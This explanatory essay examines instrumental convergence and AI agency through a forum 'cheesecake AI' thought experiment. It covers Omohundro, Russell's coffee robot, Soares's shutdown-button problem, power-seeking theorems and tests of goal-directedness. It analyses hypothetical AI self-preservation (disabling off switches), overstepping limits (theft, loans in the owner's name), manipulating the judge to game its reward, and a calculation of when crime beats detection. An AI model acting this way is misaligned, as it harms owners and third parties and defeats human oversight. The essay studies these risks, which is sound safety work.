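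*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources, the plan may well be to put the AI itself to work as an agent, since the AI is one of those resources.

Drexler answers the economic argument by arguing that customers pay for services, and that anyone able to build a self-transforming general agent could more easily build a wide range of services instead. He therefore thinks the incentive to build such an agent is "remarkably small". People needn't be a bottleneck either, because they can guide a service while developers are designing it and don't have to approve each thing it does afterwards. Developers need that guidance anyway to make something useful.

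Gwern cites Drexler's report as the opposing view, but the two are compatible in many respects. Drexler's services can include agents. Most of Gwern's examples of useful agency, such as choosing training images or deciding how long to compute, would fit inside a translation service. They show that a system gains from taking more actions, not that it gains from having a goal without limits. Gwern was right that companies would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

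The objection is weaker against moonbatmemehack than against Karnofsky, because the cheesecake AI is already an agent. Nobody approves each step it takes, and only its task is small. But competition could also enlarge the task. A bakery whose AI needs a new order for every cake may lose customers to one whose AI runs the whole shop and always looks for ways to increase profits. The first bakery would then have a strong reason to give its AI the same job.

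## The case that a small goal does not limit the means

An anonymous critic in *The Friendly AI Game* describes an AI whose only goal is to get one cheesecake accepted, and which uses a plague to achieve it. The objection rests on a general argument about instrumental goals. A system that works out its own methods will look for whatever helps, and money, computers and staying switched on help with small goals as well as large ones.

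### Chess and coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument using a machine that sounds harmless, a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) opens by claiming that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a robot with the goal of playing chess would rate being switched off very low, because it could then play no more chess. More energy and materials would help it play, and its goal gives no weight to the harm done to whoever had them before. Improving its software would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a careless change might leave it with a different goal, so it also has a reason to protect the goal it has.

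He doesn't expect simple barriers to stop the robot from changing itself. If the designers block access to its code, it will treat the block as another problem to solve. If they somehow give it an aversion to changing itself, it might build another machine to run the computations it can't. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the point about the off switch. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, but that some audience members had stood up, red in the face, to object.

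Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its programmers defined. The objection is sound for ordinary software. More computing power lets the program examine more chess positions, but guarding its own plug is never among its options, because that isn't a chess move. *Fetch the coffee* makes a similar concession about the "Javan Roomba", a simple machine with a built-in coffee routine. That machine might scald somebody's ankle, but the agent that worries people is one with no such routine, which has to work out for itself how to get the coffee.

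Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that plan in the real world and can represent their own off switch as part of it. The cheesecake AI qualifies because it has to deal with shops, money and a human judge. The chess robot supports his argument better than the cheesecake AI in one respect, because there is always another game to win and so the robot always has a use for power.

Fetching coffee is a closer match, since the job ends when somebody has the cup. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, used this example in a September 2019 Facebook exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and collects rewards. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human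 in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the optimal plan includes pressing the button.

Suppose the human would switch the robot off once in 10,000 trips. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.9999 if it leaves the human alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button, even though its designers gave it no hatred, ambition or fear of death.

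But this argument holds for *any* risk, however small, only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If pressing it caused a delay that reduced the reward by a thousandth, the robot would do better to accept the one-in-10,000 risk. Russell's example proves that a robot with a small goal has some reason to remove a threat. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the threat and on how much reward the robot would lose by removing it.

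### The last fraction of a percent

A robot with a finishable job may still have a reason to keep acting after it has done the job, because it can never be completely certain that it has finished.

Dorikka's proposal for an AI that would deposit $100 in a bank account and shut down ran into this problem. The AI would reach its maximum score once the money was in the account. cousin_it asked whether "shut down" would also stop any nanobots the AI had made, or whether they could go on consuming the Earth. Dorikka assumed that the AI could switch off whatever it controlled. Another user, roystgnr, replied that a command to shut down everything the AI controlled sounded like just the sort of event they were trying to avoid.

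Nick Tarleton's objection went deeper. Even if the AI could deposit the money with 99.9% probability by ordinary means, it might gain another 0.099% by using nanotechnology. Or it might start a nuclear war to distract anything that could get in its way. The war might destroy the bank five minutes later, but by then the AI would have its score. (Tarleton credited the idea to Carl Shulman.)

Dorikka answered that the AI would have much more reliable methods. It could hack a bank, try another if that failed, or spread a program that steals people's card details by recording their keystrokes. It would do all this faster than humans could react. This answers the concern about nuclear war well, but it is a poor defence of the proposal because the AI would instead cause a wave of cybercrime for the sake of $100.

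Dorikka also suggested giving the shut-down state infinite utility once the AI had finished the task. But any plan with even a tiny chance of success would then have infinite expected utility, so the AI would have no basis for preferring an honest deposit to a war. Tarleton, however, expected that an AI with no reward for shutting down would spend all its resources making ever more certain that it had succeeded and that no demon was deceiving it.

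The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point about an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises his argument that an AI that has apparently made ten paperclips can always gain more by checking that there really are ten than by stopping. The AI then turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, a result Bostrom calls "infrastructure profusion".

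Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains it with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron with water. Soares was MIRI's executive director. His broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so it earns nothing for extra water. But it maximises its *expected* score:

expected score = probability that the cauldron is full × 1

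The broom's score can't go above 1, but its probability of success can always get a little closer to 1. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success, and has resources to spare, will use them to become surer. It fetches more water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares says that people wanted the broom to "not try too hard", but its scoring rule doesn't include that.

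A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed simply telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that if the AI can't understand that, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that designers will be able to specify paperclips perfectly but not safety. But "as usual" is much harder to define than "ten". And, as Bostrom notes, an AI may understand exactly what people meant and still have a different goal.

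The cheesecake AI has two advantages over the broom, a deadline and a charge for resources. Suppose a cheesecake on time is worth 1 to the AI and each dollar it spends subtracts 0.001. It would then pay up to $9 to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, but no more than 90 cents to get from there to 99.99%. It would also have little reason to keep checking indefinitely, because if it discovered after the first day that the judge hadn't accepted the cheesecake, a replacement would come too late to earn much. *Superintelligence 12* similarly observes that an AI has less to gain from long-term investments when its time horizon is short and its goals take few resources to meet.

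These limits apply only to costs that the AI has to count. Johnicholas, another player, imagined that Dorikka would get the $100 and then learn that the AI had signed for a loan at ridiculous interest and several contracts to dispose of toxic waste. The cheesecake AI could similarly buy its ingredients on credit in its owner's name. If the bill arrived in month thirteen, the AI would not count the purchase as a cost. Because the AI is charged for using its own resources, it even has a reason to use other people's instead.

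### How much detection would it take?

The proposer's light penalty for breaking property law makes it possible to work out when crime pays. The following numbers are only illustrative. Say that the AI scores 1 for an accepted cheesecake, 0 for doing nothing and −0.05 if a court finds a violation, in which case it gets no credit for the cake. Lawful baking succeeds with probability 0.90, perhaps because the shop sometimes runs out of cream cheese. An unlawful plan succeeds with probability 0.999, and a court detects it with probability d. Ignoring small differences in speed and cost, and assuming that detection doesn't depend on whether the plan succeeds:

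expected utility of lawful baking = 0.90

expected utility of the unlawful plan = 0.999 × (1 − d) − 0.05 × d = 0.999 − 1.049d

The unlawful plan has the higher expected utility if d is less than 0.099 / 1.049, or about 9.4%. If lawful baking succeeds with probability 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.009 / 1.049, or about 0.9%. The table gives the threshold for other cases, including much heavier penalties.

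| Chance that lawful baking succeeds | Penalty of 0.05 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 25.0% | 0.49% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 5.0% | 0.098% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.009% |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

Crime is the AI's better option whenever the chance of detection is below the figure in the table. An easier task reduces the advantage of crime, as Dorikka thought, but that advantage disappears only when honest baking is at least as reliable as the best dishonest plan. The proposed penalty has little effect. Without it, the threshold in the 90% case would be 9.9% instead of 9.4%, because almost all of the deterrence comes from losing credit for the cake.

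In the table, the AI has to choose one plan at the start. If it has time for both, it can do better by baking lawfully first and breaking the law only if that fails. Once the lawful attempt has failed, obeying the law scores about 0, so the unlawful plan is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above about 95%. An AI like this would behave honestly nine times out of ten, or 99 times out of 100 if the task were easier. Its owner might well conclude from watching it that it was an honest baker, and would be wrong about what it does when lawful baking fails.

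This argument assumes an AI that compares every plan it can find and picks the best one. Quantilizers and low-impact rules are attempts to build an AI that does not choose plans this way.

### The virus and the judge

The critic meant the mind-altering virus to be one of these better plans. Some of moonbatmemehack's replies about time, cost, detection and deaths are stronger than others.

The reply about time relies on a one-hour limit that isn't in the specification. The credit falls steeply only at one day, so the AI could use most of a day without losing much. But the reply still has force, because a day is very little time to design a virus, produce it, infect somebody and wait for their mind to change.

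The reply about cost explains why the AI would not buy a laboratory. But the AI counts only its own resources as a cost, so breaking into a university's laboratory would be free.

The reply about detection has a worse problem. A mild virus would have to go undetected for a year, but one that killed everyone within that year would leave no legal system to find a violation.

moonbatmemehack was right that the AI gains nothing from anybody's death, but Russell, in a passage that Soares quotes, explains why this is not completely reassuring. When a system optimises for only some of the things that vary in the world, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, an AI that is judged only on how fast the cake is done might run the oven hot enough to start a fire. Still, there is a big difference between ignoring a danger and heading towards it. A virus that changes somebody's taste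 in cheesecake has no particular reason to be fatal to all of humanity. As a story about accidental extinction, the critic's plan is far-fetched.

The proposer ended by saying that it is unreasonable to count any probability of extinction as infinitely bad, as some people do, because there is always some probability. That seems right, since the rule would also forbid humans from baking. But small risks add up if people use many such machines. If each cheesecake carried a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, a thousand AIs that each made one a day would create a yearly risk of about one in 2,700.

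The AI also has a far easier way to influence the judge than a virus, because the specification lets it talk to him and affect his judgement. It could tell him that cheesecakes are supposed to be slightly burnt, or that the robot has been practising for weeks and would be pleased by a favourable verdict. This would also be fast, and it would not be a property crime.

Omohundro describes the same weakness in a chess robot whose goal is to increase an internal count of its wins, which it can do by changing the number without playing chess. His remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world, but the cheesecake proposal defines success by a person's verdict, so the AI could influence the judge just as the robot changes its count. If persuading the judge is easier than baking well, honest baking isn't the best way to reach the goal, contrary to the proposer's claim. The critic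 was right about that, although persuading the judge doesn't involve killing anyone.

### Brakes

The best-known reply to Russell's coffee robot came from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published "Don't fear the Terminator". "Don't fear the Terminator" argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive for dominance any more than horns do. Russell answered that his robot needed no such drive, and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond.

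LeCun's first point was that the robot's self-preservation disappears as soon as it has brought the coffee, and then anyone can turn it off. This is an advantage of small goals, and the cheesecake AI would share it after a day or so. But it only limits how long the robot has a reason to resist, not what it might do in the meantime. In Russell's example, the robot switches off the human before it brings the coffee.

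He also thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new ones later, since nobody builds cars without brakes. The cheesecake specification partly supports him, because even though it was written in a comment thread, it already has safeguards against overbaking, overspending and theft. But the table shows that the safeguard against theft is weak, even though the specification's author included it deliberately.

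LeCun gave his employer, Facebook, as an example of good maintenance, because it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this supported his own point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought this was unremarkable because, in his view, people always correct bad incentives when the side effects appear. They mostly disagreed about whether people would get the chance to make a correction. Facebook's engineers could change its ranking software, which had no plan for preventing them.

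Soares describes how hard it is to make a capable planner accept being switched off, even if its goal is small. His example is a broom that has to fill a cauldron. Suppose a button changes the broom's goal from "fill the cauldron" to "be suspended". The broom has a reason to get somebody to press the button if being suspended earns a higher score than filling the cauldron, and a reason to stop them if it earns a lower one. The designers might adjust the scores so that the broom expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The broom then has no reason to tamper with the button, but the adjustment is mathematically equivalent to making the broom believe that nobody will ever press it. The broom would therefore approve an update that deleted the button as useless code. In 2017, Soares and his colleagues knew of no method that met all their requirements.

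LeCun's remaining replies were about what to do if the safeguards failed. He said that any machine is open to physical attack, and that a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He also said people could build a second AI solely to neutralise the first, and that it would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence that they always do. Bengio suspected Russell was worried that the defensive machines would have weapons and might have faulty objectives of their own. LeCun compared them to police with power only over AI systems.

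Zador questioned whether killing the human is the robot's best plan. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because other people will retaliate, and that an omnipotent robot could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around the off switch. He compared the plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that he had only described the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid.

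Zador was right that the toy model leaves out retaliation, which could easily outweigh a tiny risk of being switched off. But a maximiser doesn't prefer natural answers. It picks 642 and −638 if they score even slightly better, so its choice depends on how much it stands to lose in each situation. Retaliation would be a serious risk for a cheesecake AI with one robot in one kitchen, but much less of one for a superhuman AI that expected to avoid it.

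LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, and that the participants were arguing about "the sex of angels". His claim about autonomy was reasonable in 2019 but no longer is, because companies now sell agents that choose their own steps.

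### Does having a goal lead to seeking power?

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, finds the whole exchange confused. He was trying to prove mathematically that different goals lead to the same instrumental goals. He thinks the participants should have fixed an environment, stated their beliefs about which goals the robot might have, and then debated how *probable* it is that seeking power is optimal.

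Turner and his colleagues published theorems on this in 2021. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, counts them among several attempts to state the idea formally. To see the basic reasoning, suppose a robot can either shut down now or stay on and later choose one of three other outcomes. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, staying on is the best choice three times out of four. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, it is the best choice 99 times out of 100.

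Counting of this kind depends on four conditions:

- staying on, or gaining resources, really does open up more outcomes;
- the robot's possible goals are spread fairly evenly over those outcomes;
- the robot chooses whatever is best for its goal;
- it cares about outcomes that are some way off.

The cheesecake AI meets the first condition, because a robot that is on and has money and a kitchen can do more than one that is off. It also meets the third if we assume, as in the game, that it is a superhuman maximiser.

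It fails the second, because the designers have chosen its goal. Most possible goals favour staying on, but that is weak evidence about a goal they picked for being unusually modest. It also largely fails the fourth, because an AI that earns almost nothing after tomorrow has no use for extra outcomes that become available next month. The reasoning therefore gives no grounds for expecting the AI to build up long-term power. The AI still has Russell's narrower reason to avoid being switched off before the cheesecake is done.

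The second condition could matter again if designers fail to give an AI the goal they chose. Soares points out that natural selection shaped humans entirely for passing on their genes, yet people want love, justice and good food, and they use birth control. If training can fail similarly, a machine that bakes on request may have some other goal, and nobody would know how far ahead it plans. Turner now thinks it is a misconception to treat the reward used in training as the system's goal. In his view, reward is more like a setting that controls how much each example changes the system. A theorem about what is optimal for a given reward may therefore not describe what a trained system will do.

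Philosophers have also tested the general claim, with mixed results. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards preserving its present desires. The first gives some independent support to this part of the critics' case, since Soares's broom shows the same bias in an extreme form. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second, arguing that an agent can be good at choosing means without preserving its goals. If so, an owner who wanted to change the order to strudel halfway through might meet less resistance than Omohundro would predict.

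A bias is also much weaker than a prediction. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains that Gallow separates the claim that power would be *useful* for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will *pursue* it. A car would be useful to nearly everyone in a city, but many people don't buy one because of the price or because the bus is good enough. The cheesecake AI could likewise find a second robot useful and still not think it worth acquiring.

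*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that agents will seek power has at least some truth, but may not help much in predicting what they do. Without knowing an agent's final goals, one can't always tell which option gives it more power, since a baker gains more from a bigger oven and a courier from a van. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because such power would serve almost any goal. It is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of the superhuman AI that the game's rules assume than that of a machine barely able to run a kitchen.

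Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence claim, in which agents seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. He concludes that none of the leading defences establishes this version. That puts the burden of argument on those who predict disaster, though it doesn't prove that such agents would be safe.

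These criticisms weaken Omohundro's claim about almost every powerful AI more than they weaken the objection in the thread. The anonymous critic needed to show only that one AI with a known goal had a harmful plan that scored better than baking, not that most goals lead to power-seeking. Theft is such a plan on a day when the shop has run out of cream cheese, though the virus probably isn't one.

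## What separates an agent from a rock

The worries about theft and plague concern a system that chooses its methods to suit a goal, which a rock can't do. Deciding whether the cheesecake AI is an "intelligent rock" therefore requires a way to tell agents from rocks, and this is harder than it looks.

### Everything maximises something

The cheesecake AI has a utility function, but in 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that having one doesn't make something an agent, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a rock rolls down a hill and comes to rest against a fence. We can define a utility function that gives 1 point to exactly those events and 0 to anything else that might have happened. The rock's behaviour gets the maximum score on that function.

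Shah was criticising a common use of "coherence arguments", which is to conclude that any advanced AI will pursue goals the way Omohundro's chess robot does. In one example of these arguments, somebody prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can collect three pennies from this person and hand back the original fruit. Theorems in this tradition show that people with suitably consistent preferences act as if they were maximising expected utility.

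Shah thinks the step fails. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the general reason: whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. Shah's example was a robot that just twitches. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* distinguishes this robot from one that wants to twitch for as long as possible. The second robot would be dangerous because it would have a reason to guard its power supply. The first twitches until somebody unplugs it, but it still perfectly maximises the function that rewards whatever its twitching causes.

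AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disputes the wider conclusion. Other critics of Shah point out that developers usually train AI systems by grading results, so a system that wasted energy going in circles would get bad grades. That argument is reasonable, but it adds the premise that the system cares about results. moonbatmemehack supplied this premise for the cheesecake AI by ranking results in advance, so one can predict that the AI will try a second shop if the first has no cream cheese. The function made up for the rock can't be used to predict anything, because nobody could write it down until the rock had stopped.

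### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks people are justified in treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps them predict what it will do. He calls this the intentional stance, and contrasts it with predicting a thing's behavior from its physical make-up or from what its designers built it to do.

*comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* illustrates this with the twitching robot and a chess program. A short program that prints "it twitches again" over and over would describe the robot. A program that models the whole world and finds the behaviour with the highest utility would be much longer and predict no better. Assuming a goal does help with the chess program, because asking "what would I do here if I wanted to win?" gives a decent guess at once, while working through its code by hand would take ages.

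Shah replied that many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if they were pursuing goals, and this may be the best model his relatives have. That doesn't mean the laptops will take over the world. If a test depends on what helps an observer, the result may reflect the observer's ignorance more than the machine itself. Someone else answered that the test also counts a mouse as an agent, and nobody fears mice, so being an agent can't be enough to make something dangerous. That seems right, so Manfred could accept that the cheesecake AI is an agent and still call it harmless.

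Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows rules that turn inputs into outputs, and an "agent" mostly does whatever best serves some goal. If both descriptions start out equally likely, then:

probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules. A falling stone is classified as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls in a curve and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20°" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is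 clearly an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be an enormous list of numbers.

They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The odds in this table follow from the probabilities they report:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
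| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route gave better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because that balloon was hard to reach and few rules would have led there. So an agent doesn't have to be good at pursuing its goal.

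The results depend on which goals the researchers allow. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but the researchers had allowed only the four balloons as goals, so "stay close to the walls" was never a candidate. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and his co-authors tested their method only in small gridworlds like this one.

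### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper also imagines a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake this rock for an agent, because it stops the water as well as it could if that were its purpose. The rock doesn't meet the paper's definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider and water flowed past it.

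Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way.

chance of cheese if it chooses right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

chance of cheese if it chooses left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

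The mouse should choose right. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, the two figures swap, so it should choose left. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches is an agent, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right isn't, although nobody could have told the two apart by watching them before the ice changed.

This definition also gives a way to investigate what a system is trying to influence. Suppose the cheesecake AI compliments the judge on his palate. To find out whether it is flattering him to get a favourable verdict, its owner could tell it truthfully that this judge marks down anyone who flatters him. If the compliments stop, they were probably a means to the verdict, but if they continue, they may just be a habit of speech.

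But the definition has the awkward consequence that a thermostat alone is not an agent, though the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If its heater began cooling the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems the same way. The training process is an agent because training in a different environment would produce different behaviour, but the finished system generally isn't, because its rule for choosing actions is frozen.

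This is hard to accept for a kitchen robot. Suppose that after its training ends, it finds a knob that turns the opposite way from every knob it has used before. It turns the knob, sees the flame go down, and turns the knob back. Its underlying rule hasn't changed, but that rule includes "watch what happens and correct yourself", so in practice the robot has adapted. Whether it counts as an agent under this definition depends on whether one compares its rules or its actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its own definition of agency on this one, also requires a system to be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. The robot could meet that requirement even if its software never changed, but a thermostat couldn't.

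### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They take a possible goal, work out how a system of any given skill would behave if it had that goal and were otherwise as random as possible, and see how well the best of these models predicts the system's real choices:

score = average log-probability of its choices under the best goal-based model − log-probability under blind guessing

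In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is −0.50 and the second is −0.69, so it scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. It also scores 0.69 if it always runs away, since this is just as unlikely to be an accident. If it chooses at random, it scores 0. The maximum rises with the number of choices, and a rock that never has more than one option can't score above 0.

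Multiplying every utility by a million doesn't change the goal-directedness score, so the score doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A robot pursuing a cheesecake can get the same score as one pursuing world domination.

Difficulty does matter, because success is weak evidence that a system was aiming for a goal when many ways of behaving lead to it. One experiment used a grid with a cliff along one side and made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, even though the system always behaved optimally. Making a cheesecake takes a long series of correct steps in the right order, so getting one repeatedly is good evidence of a goal, either in the machine or in the people who set it up. This supports moonbatmemehack's reply that a trivial goal can still be demanding.

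Shah's problem returns if researchers measure the wrong things. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about results rather than actions. They also warn that two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference sends them into different surroundings. The method also requires researchers to try out many kinds of behaviour in the environment, which is much harder in a real kitchen than in a simulated grid.

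### An answer that depends on the observer

All these tests require someone to choose what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They then argue that an observer has to make a choice about each condition:

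- Somebody who explores with a stick could be an agent holding a tool, or the stick could be part of the agent.
- A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it has in some sense acted, but the energy came from elsewhere. Which thing counts as the source depends on the causes one includes in the model.
- A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. A rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.
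- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and isn't if only a change of rule counts.

The last of these choices makes the kitchen robot with the backwards knob a hard case. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have no formal proof yet.

Their claim still allows some answers to be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but drivers on the same road can still agree about who is speeding. Someone deciding whether to leave a robot alone in a kitchen wants to know what the robot, as sold, will do when something unexpected happens, and that purpose settles most of the choices. They have no use for a frame in which the rock is an agent, because it doesn't help them predict the rock's behavior any better than knowing about gravity does.

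### Scoring breadth

An agent may be very stupid. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for intelligence that rewards success in many different settings:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

The system is π. An environment μ is any world that responds to the system's actions and gives reward according to a computable rule. V is the total reward the system can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description.

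A one-task expert scores badly because the score is a sum over infinitely many environments, and the expert earns a reward in only a few of them. If it earns the full reward in one 20-bit environment and none anywhere else, its score is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An agent that earns a tenth of the reward in each of 1,000 such environments scores 100 times as much. A machine that makes perfect cheesecakes but can do nothing else would therefore get a tiny score, and so would an unbeatable chess program.

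The general cheesecake AI could also get a low score, but for a different reason. The formula works only if a system tries to earn whatever reward each environment offers. In an environment that rewards winning at chess, the cheesecake AI may ignore the board because a win gets it no closer to a cheesecake. A low score can therefore mean either that a system is unable to do something or that it has no reason to.

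It is also a definition rather than a practical test, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any single number can measure general intelligence, because there are countless goals and environments and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight them. If one model gives a system a general intelligence score of 3.56, another model, about as plausible, will give it a very different score.

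### Four cases

No one seems to have run these tests on dessert-making machines, so the table shows what the definitions imply for a rock on a hillside, a working thermostat, a production line that mixes, fills and bakes on a fixed schedule, and a robot that can make a cheesecake in an unfamiliar kitchen.

| Case | Orseau and colleagues: does a goal predict it better than a mechanism? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | MacDermott and colleagues: how goal-directed are its choices? | Legg and Hutter: how widely does it succeed? |
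|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | Not at all, as it has no choices | Hardly anywhere |
| Thermostat | Borderline | No, unless its designers count as part of the system | Highly, if the goal is a steady temperature | Hardly anywhere |
| Fixed production line | Probably not, as its schedule is simpler | No, unless its engineers count | Highly, if its settings count as choices | Hardly anywhere |
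| Adaptable robot | Yes | Yes, if correcting its actions counts | Highly | More widely, but the score stays low if it can only cook |

The tests give different results for the cheesecake production line. Very few of the possible settings for its timers and valves produce cheesecakes, so by one test it can look highly goal-directed. But somebody else chose those settings. If a supplier delivers runnier cream cheese, the line will make runny cheesecakes until an engineer adjusts it.

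The robot's case is much clearer, because an unfamiliar kitchen provides an easy version of the experiment with the ice. The same actions have different effects there. For example, the left-hand knob lights a different burner, and the drawer that held spoons at home holds batteries. A robot that still gets its cheesecake must be choosing its actions for their results. By any of these tests, moonbatmemehack's AI would be nothing like a rock, because it has to deal with shops, appliances and a judge that its designers never described to it.

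### Whether a trivial goal counts against intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which implies that a very intelligent being might devote itself to a cheesecake. Some people feel that it wouldn't, but knowing how to bring about a result is different from preferring that result. Chess grandmasters spend decades trying to trap a wooden king, and nobody thinks they are less intelligent because little depends on it. The thesis is about which goals are possible, though, and doesn't show which ones AI systems are likely to have.

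The AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked a common scenario in which a superintelligence follows a badly worded goal to an absurd conclusion. For example, someone asks it to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that an AI so confused about what people mean would never have become powerful. In another example, a gardening AI has to pick strawberries, and its planning software concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows that the strawberries will arrive as charcoal and that its planning software is faulty, and it can hear people in the kitchen protesting. Loosemore found it ludicrous to call such a machine superintelligent if it went ahead anyway. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that interpreting what people mean and balancing conflicting aims are part of intelligence.

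If they are right, the cheesecake proposal is safer than the anonymous critic thought. An AI clever enough to design a mind-altering virus would know that "a person judges it reasonably good" wasn't meant to include infecting that person.

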